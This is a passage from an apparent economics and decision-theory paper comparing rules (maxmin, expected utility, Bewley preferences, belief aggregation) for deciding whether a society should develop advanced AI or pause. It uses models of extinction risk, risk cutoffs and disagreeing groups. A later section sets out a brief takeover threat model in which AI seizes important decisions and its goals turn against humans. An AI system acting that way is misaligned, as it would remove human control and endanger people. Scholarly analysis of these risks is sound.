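As Sunstein explains, Rawls recommended maximin only when three conditions hold: the chooser can't rely on any probabilities, she cares very little about what she could gain above the guaranteed minimum, and the options she rejects could have outcomes she can hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner builds a precautionary principle for regulation on these conditions, and adds that the threat must be realistic. In his example, one option leads either to $100 or to being shot, and another leads either to $50 or to a slap on the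 wrist. If you have no idea of the probabilities, the extra $50 hardly seems worth the risk of being shot.

People disagree about whether AI satisfies Rawls's second condition. For someone who values the status quo at 0.99, abundance is a small gain, and the choice resembles Gardiner's example. Ben values the status quo at 0.2, so he cares a great deal about the gain. Neither is making a mistake about probability. A society that adopts maximin because of Rawls's conditions therefore favours some members' tastes over others'.

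Sunstein also warns that eliminating the worst case can impose serious risks and costs, remove the chance of a "miracle", or create new risks of unknown probability. A pause could do any of these, for example by delaying medical advances or letting a less careful country take the lead. If pausing could also end in extinction, it has the same worst outcome as continuing, and maximin no longer favours either. Regulators who apply maximin only to the new technology get a clear answer because they leave out the dangers of the alternative. They can still compare the options using maxmin expected utility if someone can bound the probability of catastrophe under each.

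Deferring a decision to gather data can turn uncertainty into measurable risk, and until 2023 the US government's guidance on regulation told agencies to consider doing so. But the guidance also noted that delay has costs. Sunstein points out that the uncertainty that makes agencies want to wait will probably also prevent them from calculating those costs.

### Extinction and expected welfare

The Australian minister and economist Andrew Leigh keeps closer to Harsanyi. In a May 2026 lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), he concedes that Knightian uncertainty makes expected values harder to use but argues that governments would lose a disciplined way to think about extinction if they abandoned cost–benefit analysis. He measures social welfare as

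*W* = E ∫ *e*^(−ρ*t*) *u*(*cₜ*) *Sₜ* d*t*,

where *cₜ* is consumption at time *t*, ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, and *Sₜ* is 1 while humanity survives and 0 for ever afterwards. A recession lowers *cₜ* for a while. Extinction removes everything that would have followed.

Leigh cites calculations by the economist Charles Jones, based on what people will pay to reduce small risks to their own lives. In some versions, spending 1% of GDP a year to reduce the existential risk from AI is worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing, and in Jones's baseline the figure is above 8%. Such arguments may not need an exact probability, because if some spending on safety is worthwhile at every probability that anyone takes seriously, followers of Savage, Bewley, and Gilboa and Schmeidler can all support it. The choice between developing AI and pausing is harder. Leigh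 mentions a model by Growiec and Prettner in which people would rather not develop transformative AI at all under some assumptions, but not under others.

Leigh also says that when the downside is terminal, uncertainty is a reason to do more to prevent it, because nobody can learn from the failure and try again. His formula doesn't include ambiguity aversion, although this argument may sound like it. Suppose the risk of extinction is either 2% or 20% in every decade, and both rates are equally credible. The chance of surviving ten decades is about 82% in the first case and 11% in the second, an average of 46%. If we knew the risk was 11% per decade, the chance would be only 31%. With the same average risk, uncertainty about the rate makes long survival more likely.

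His conclusion can still follow from expected utility in other ways. He suspects that official estimates are too low, partly because they leave out dangers that nobody has imagined, and this would justify using a higher probability. Society may also be able to learn more before it takes the risk. If a study could reveal whether *p* is 2% or 20%, a society that values the status quo at 0.85 would develop in the first case and pause in the second. That plan is worth 0.915 on average, compared with 0.89 for developing immediately, so society should accept the delay if it lowers expected utility by less than 0.025. Carol wouldn't give up anything for the study if she uses maxmin, since her worst case is 0.85 with or without it. Expected utility therefore gives society a better reason than maxmin does to be careful about AI in the hope of learning more.

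### What remains of the premise

Deep uncertainty doesn't affect Harsanyi's premise for lotteries with known odds. It does weaken the claim that a rational society must have one probability for AI catastrophe, because a government may be unable to give its citizens any reason for the number it uses. But the lack of a justified number isn't an argument for planning around the worst one, and a society can still choose to maximise expected utility for practical reasons, such as avoiding the reversals that troubled Carol.

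Those practical reasons are strongest when a government decides repeatedly and learns as it goes, for example when it approves AI models one release at a time. It can then correct a poor probability, and a rule that makes it refuse tests would do lasting damage. The reasons are weaker for a single irreversible decision with little evidence, because the government cannot revise its probability later. Adopting expected utility does not restore Harsanyi's theorem in either case, since the theorem also requires citizens to maximise expected utility with the same probabilities. For example, if a society of people like Carol develops AI based on an 11% estimate, its policy is consistent but every member opposes it.

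## What would each rule recommend about developing advanced AI?

Economists have calculated how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for the growth that AI might bring. Their models use one probability and one agent who stands for everybody, so they leave out ambiguity and disagreement. But the models do provide estimates of how good the status quo is compared with abundance, for which the examples so far used made-up numbers.

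### How much risk do the economic models accept?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that would raise the growth of consumption from 2% to 10% a year but might kill everyone as soon as society adopts it. His planner maximises expected total utility and gives death a utility of zero. She adopts the AI if the probability of extinction is below

δ* = 1 − *U*(without AI) / *U*(with AI).

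This means *p* must be below 1 − *s*, because the ratio is *s*, the value of the status quo on a scale from extinction to successful AI. For example, a planner with *s* = 0.65 accepts risks of up to 35%.

The cutoff depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, measured by the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit. If γ is 2, utility has a ceiling, and with Jones's numbers the average American's utility is already six sevenths of it.

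| What AI brings if nobody dies | Cutoff, γ close to 1 | Cutoff, γ = 2 | Cutoff, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the usual death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |

Medical progress raises the cutoffs for γ = 2 and γ = 3 much more than infinite wealth does. People near the ceiling gain little from more consumption, but living to 200 instead of 100 gives them more years at the ceiling.

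Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a similar model and reach a much stricter answer. In their baseline case, AI raises growth to 30% a year, society discounts the future at 3%, and γ is 1.5. Their planner then accepts a risk of immediate extinction only below 0.28%. This limit rises to about 45% if γ is 1 and falls to about 0.001% if γ is 2.

Attitudes to risk explain only part of the gap between the two papers. Jones assumes that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, based on the values US policymakers use. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their published cutoffs imply that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption in the baseline case. If we keep their growth rates, discount rate and γ but use Jones's value of six, the cutoff rises from 0.28% to about 16%.

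### Whom does the representative agent represent?

Harsanyi's theorem would justify using a single agent to represent everyone if everyone maximised expected utility with the same probabilities. Growiec and Prettner admit it's unclear how people's differing patience and attitudes to risk would combine, and call the subject "uncharted territory".

Making the single agent ambiguity averse is easy. In a simpler version of Jones's model, a planner chooses how many years society runs an AI that delivers 10% annual growth. If γ is 1 and the risk of extinction is 1% a year, the planner runs it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If the risk is 2% a year, she never switches it on. Jones invented both risk figures and thinks neither can be ruled out. A planner who gives them equal weight would run the AI for about seven and a half years, whereas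 a maxmin planner who considers both possible would use the 2% figure and leave it off.

It is harder to say whose preferences this maxmin planner has. Gajdos and his colleagues' theorem implies that she can't represent ambiguity-averse people with different tastes while respecting both unanimity and statewise dominance. People's tastes already differ in Jones's model because the value of a year of life rises with income. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, his formula gives a cutoff of 10% for someone with half the average consumption, 4.9% for the average person, and 2.4% for someone with twice the average. The poorer person therefore values the status quo at 0.90 and the richer one at 0.976, which satisfies the diversity condition.

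The conflict between these two people would be small. If both use maxmin and the probability of some event ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, as it did for Ada and Ben, each would gain only about 0.011 by replacing the event with a fair coin. An economist might reasonably ignore that and use one maxmin agent as an approximation. But people also differ in their attitudes to risk, and changing γ from 1 to 2 moves the status quo from 0.65 to 0.951.

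A maxmin agent isn't always the more careful one, either. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that society will develop AI and asks how much it should spend on making it safer. With a 1% risk and his other central values, the answer is 15.8% of GDP a year. Since nobody knows the right values, he also draws them at random and finds the best level of spending for each draw, which averages just over 8%. In these draws, the risk ranges from 0% to 2%, and the share of it that spending could remove ranges from none to all. A maxmin agent who took those whole ranges seriously would spend nothing, because in her worst case the risk is 2% and spending would make her poorer without reducing it.

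Growiec and Prettner also doubt that the actual decision will reflect the preferences of anything like a representative agent. They expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to decide, and think these people's careers suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. They call this a dictatorial way of combining preferences, though these people would hold real power, unlike the dictator in the theorem.

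### A regulator who plans for the worst

In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) apply worst-case reasoning to a different unknown, which is how a company learns about the harm its technology may cause. The company learns privately as it develops the technology. The regulator doesn't know what it will learn, how fast, or whether it will learn anything, so she chooses the policy that does best in the worst case across all possible ways of learning.

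The best policy is to charge the company a fixed fee for taking part, leave development untaxed up to a set limit, and ban it beyond that. The company always wants to develop at least as far as the regulator does. So if bad news makes the company want to stop early, the regulator would want to stop too, and she has no reason to interfere before the limit.

The regulator needs the limit because each month without a disaster may reassure the company just enough to continue for another, even though she would stop if she had the same information. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism. Without a hard limit, the regulator's worst result can be arbitrarily bad. If she also learns about the technology, the limit should move as her beliefs change.

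In this model, the regulator and the company start from the same single probability of harm. The ambiguity concerns what the company will discover, so the model offers no way to choose between some citizens' initial risk estimate of 5% and others' estimate of 60%. Mudekereza's planner starts from conflicting beliefs about AI, but her recommendation depends on which beliefs she is allowed to choose, as the next example shows.

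### Two groups and one decision

Take again the two groups whose ranges for the probability of catastrophe were 1–5% and 20–60%, and call them the optimists and the pessimists. They are equally large, and everyone uses maxmin and has the same tastes. Catastrophe is worth 0, abundance 1, and pausing 0.65, which matches Jones's 35% cutoff. (The groups and their ranges are illustrations, as are the other numbers below that don't come from a named source.)

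The optimists value developing at 0.95 and want to go ahead, while the pessimists value it at 0.40 and want to pause. The Pareto principle can't rank the two options because the groups disagree. Statewise dominance can't either, because developing is better than pausing if control holds and worse if it fails.

| Rule | Probability of catastrophe used | Value of developing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
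| Maxmin over the hull | 60% | 0.40 | Pause |
| Minimum of individual valuations | 60%, from the pessimists | 0.40 | Pause |
| Maxmin over the averaged set | 32.5% | 0.675 | Develop |
| Equally weighted sum of maxmin valuations | 5% for optimists, 60% for pessimists | 0.675 | Develop |
| Expected utility with averaged midpoints | 21.5% | 0.785 | Develop |
| Bewley preferences over the hull | Every figure from 1% to 60% | 0.40 to 0.99 | No ranking |

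Both groups fear the same thing, so averaging their worst-case probabilities gives the same result as averaging the valuations based on them. The averaged set and the sum therefore give the same value, as they do for every act when tastes are identical. The two values can differ when people have different tastes. Ada and Ben's policy *g*, for example, totals 0.41 under the sum but is worth 0.5 to a society that uses the averaged set.

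Society only narrowly chooses to develop under both of these rules. It would pause if the pessimists' highest estimate were 66% instead of 60%, or if pessimists made up 55% of the population. Under the smooth model, the choice is also sensitive to *a*. If society gives equal weight to the groups' midpoints, 3% and 40%, and uses the exponential φ from earlier, developing is worth 0.667 when *a* = 10, so society develops, and 0.635 when *a* = 20, so it pauses.

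Mudekereza's planner could defend either developing or pausing. If λ is 1 and she picks the beliefs in the hull that give the highest welfare, she uses the 1% estimate, values developing at 0.98 and goes ahead. If she has to use the whole hull, she values developing at 0.29 and pauses.

A Bewley society can't rank the two acts because the hull is so wide. If it used the averaged set instead, developing would be worth between 0.675 and 0.895, which is always more than 0.65, so society would develop. With the hull, it needs a further principle to choose between the acts, such as Bewley's inertia.

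### How much does the choice of rule matter?

The status quo value of 0.65 comes from the most risk-tolerant case in Jones's results for 10% growth. The next table keeps the two groups' beliefs but uses the status quo values implied by other cutoffs.

| Assumptions | Value of pausing | Hull or minimum | Averaged set or sum | Averaged midpoints | Bewley over the hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones: infinite consumption, γ close to 1 | 0.066 | Develop | Develop | Develop | Develop |
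| Jones: 10% growth, half the death rate, γ close to 1 | 0.428 | Pause | Develop | Develop | No ranking |
| Growiec and Prettner: 30% growth, γ = 1 | 0.546 | Pause | Develop | Develop | No ranking |
| Jones: 10% growth, half the death rate, γ = 2 | 0.710 | Pause | Pause | Develop | No ranking |
| Jones: 10% growth, γ = 2 | 0.951 | Pause | Pause | Pause | No ranking |
| Growiec and Prettner: baseline | 0.997 | Pause | Pause | Pause | Pause |

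If AI brings only faster growth and γ is 2, every rule that gives an answer recommends a pause. Arguments about how to combine beliefs matter most if people value the status quo at between 0.40 and 0.785. A society could well be in that range if it expects AI to extend life substantially, so medical forecasts may deserve as much attention as the dispute between maxmin and expected utility.

Under Growiec and Prettner's baseline, the choice of aggregation rule doesn't affect this decision, because even the optimists' lowest estimate of the risk, 1%, is more than three times the acceptable level. But that baseline depends on the very high value of life described above, and few people act as if they would trade 430 years of consumption for one more year of life.

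### When the pause is ambiguous too

Suppose again that *s* = 0.65, but that the value of a pause is also ambiguous, as in one of Carol's examples. Everyone agrees that pausing could be worth anything from 0.35 to 0.65, and that any value in this range is compatible with any value of *p*.

Maxmin over the hull now recommends developing, because its worst case for developing is still 0.40 but its worst case for pausing has fallen to 0.35. The minimum of individual valuations also switches to developing, for the same reason. The other complete rules already favoured developing and now do so by a wider margin. The most cautious rule therefore favours a pause only if the worst case for pausing is better than the pessimists' worst case for developing AI.

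The Bewley society still has no ranking, since developing could be worth 0.40 while pausing is worth 0.65. Its ranking depends on whether the two uncertainties are connected. Suppose the value of pausing is 0.65 − 0.5*p*, perhaps because another country may release an equally dangerous AI during the pause. Over the hull, this value runs from 0.645 down to 0.35, almost the same range as before. But pausing is now at its worst when developing is too, and developing is better at every probability from 1% to 60%, so the Bewley society would choose to develop. Maxmin gives the same answer with or without the connection, because it compares the worst case of each act separately.

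### The rules side by side

The two groups had identical tastes, which is the easiest case for every rule. The next table shows what each rule guarantees when tastes may differ. Its last column gives each rule's two recommendations, first when pausing is worth exactly 0.65 and then for the independent range from 0.35 to 0.65.

| Rule | Follows unanimous preferences? | Statewise dominance? | Ranks every pair? | Information needed | Recommendation |
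|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin over the hull | Only where tastes agree | Yes | Yes | Tastes, weights on tastes, the outer limits of all beliefs | Pause; develop |
| Minimum of individual valuations | Yes | No | Yes | Valuations on a scale that allows comparisons between people | Pause; develop |
| Maxmin over the averaged set | Only where tastes agree | Yes | Yes | Tastes, every prior set, weights on both | Develop; develop |
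| Sum of maxmin valuations | Yes | No | Yes | Each person's valuation of each act, weights | Develop; develop |
| Expected utility with averaged midpoints | Not always, even where tastes agree | Yes | Yes | Tastes, one probability per person, weights on both | Develop; develop |
| Bewley preferences over the hull | Only where tastes agree and every plausible distribution supports the preference | Yes | No | Tastes, weights on tastes, the outer limits of all beliefs | No ranking; no ranking |

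Averaging midpoints can override people even when they want the same things, as it did in the society of people like Carol.

Which rule a government can use may depend on the information it has. Existing surveys collect single probabilities, which would be roughly enough for the midpoint rule if respondents reported their midpoints. All the other rules need people's ranges, or at least choices that reveal them. The hull also gives people a strong incentive to exaggerate. If the pessimists reported 70% instead of 60%, the value of developing would fall by 0.10 under the hull and by 0.05 under the averaged set.

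Every rule also needs a list of states, and nobody has a complete one for AI. *Dark Speculation* (2025) calls this "radical uncertainty", a term from Kay and King. Using only two states, "control holds" and "control fails", avoids the problem by putting every unimagined disaster in the second. A citizen can therefore hardly be confident about the upper end of her probability range for that state.

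### Deciding in stages

A government can also pause for a while and then develop. Jones notes that spending on safety may lower the risk, and that it may be best to wait until further work no longer helps. Houlden's idea of an optimal pause appears in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*,

 which builds on Jones's model. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code, and the new version finds that a pause of some length is best in certain cases.

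With these two groups, a temporary pause could make the rules agree. Suppose several years of safety research would halve every estimate of the risk, so that the optimists' range becomes 0.5–2.5% and the pessimists' 10–30%. Suppose also that the delay would lower everyone's utility by 0.04.

| Rule | Develop now | Pause, then develop | Pause for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin over the hull | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
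| Averaged set or sum | 0.675 | 0.798 | 0.65 |
| Averaged midpoints | 0.785 | 0.853 | 0.65 |

All these rules now choose the temporary pause, although they disagreed when the only choice was between developing at once and never developing. The optimists still object, because by their estimates the research would reduce the risk by at most 2.5 percentage points, while the delay is as bad as adding 4 points of risk. The Bewley society can't rank the temporary pause against developing now, because its hull includes the optimists' estimates. The result also depends on the research succeeding. If the research changed nobody's estimates, the society that uses the hull would never end the pause.

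The order in which gains and risks arrive also matters. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth can't accelerate much until AI has automated the vast majority of the steps that hold production back, so the large gains come late. The risks may come early, because damaging a single step can cause great harm. For example, an AI that is superhuman only at writing software could help someone attack the financial system. A government that judged each stage of development only by that stage's own gains and risks might therefore stop early, even under a rule that favours the programme as a whole.

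### Unequal gains and different values for the status quo

Not everyone will benefit equally if AI goes well. Suppose half the members of each group get only 0.7 from successful AI, because the profits go to other people, while the rest still get 1. Success is worth 0.85 to society on average. The value of developing falls to 0.34 under the hull, 0.574 under the averaged set or the sum, and 0.667 with averaged midpoints. The averaged set and the sum now recommend a pause, so a policy that shares the gains more widely could reverse that recommendation without making AI safer. This calculation assumes that we can compare the two halves' gains on one scale, which we can't establish from their preferences alone.

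The groups may also value the status quo differently. If the optimists value it at 0.35 and the pessimists at 0.95, the average is still 0.65, and only the minimum of individual valuations changes its recommendation. Its score for pausing becomes 0.35, the optimists' valuation, while its score for developing remains 0.40, the pessimists' valuation, so it recommends developing. It no longer agrees with maxmin over the hull, because it compares the optimists' dissatisfaction with a pause to the pessimists' fear of AI.

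### What else can happen if a government develops AI?

The calculation assumed that developing leads either to abundance or to catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner break the path to catastrophe into four steps: transformative AI arrives (*p*₁), it takes over the important decisions (*p*₂), and its goals either conflict with human flourishing from the start (*p*₃) or go wrong later in a way that nobody can correct (*p*₄). The probability of doom is

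*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

If each of the four probabilities is 50%, doom has a probability of about 19%. Abundance has a probability of only about 6%, because it requires a takeover by an AI whose goals are right and stay right. In the remaining 75% of cases, transformative AI never arrives or never takes over. If those cases are about as good as the status quo, which is worth 0.65, developing is worth 0.06 + 0.75 × 0.65 = 0.55, and society should pause. Treating every outcome other than doom as abundance would instead make developing worth 0.81, and society should develop. Two citizens with the same tastes who both answer "19%" in a survey may therefore have good reasons to want opposite policies.

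Small uncertainties about each step also produce a wide range for the probability of doom. If each of the four probabilities could be from 40% to 60%, the probability of doom could be from about 10% to 30%. Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates for the separate steps.

### More than one government

All the rules assume a single society whose choice settles whether anyone develops AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead models a race in which a catastrophe would hurt every competitor. The risk enters everyone's payoffs, so it cancels out when each competitor decides when to deploy. As a result, the prospect of a worse catastrophe doesn't slow the race.

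A milder version of the problem arises between two countries that both use maxmin over the hull. If its rival pauses, each country prefers to pause, since maxmin values pausing at 0.65 and developing at 0.40. Suppose instead that the rival is certain to develop an AI with the same probability of catastrophe, *p*, for everyone, and that a country that stays out gets only 90% of the benefits if control holds. Pausing is then worth 0.9(1 − *p*) and developing is worth 1 − *p*, so developing is better at every probability in the hull, and even a Bewley society would develop. Whether two equally cautious countries both pause or both develop therefore depends on whether they can rely on each other to pause.
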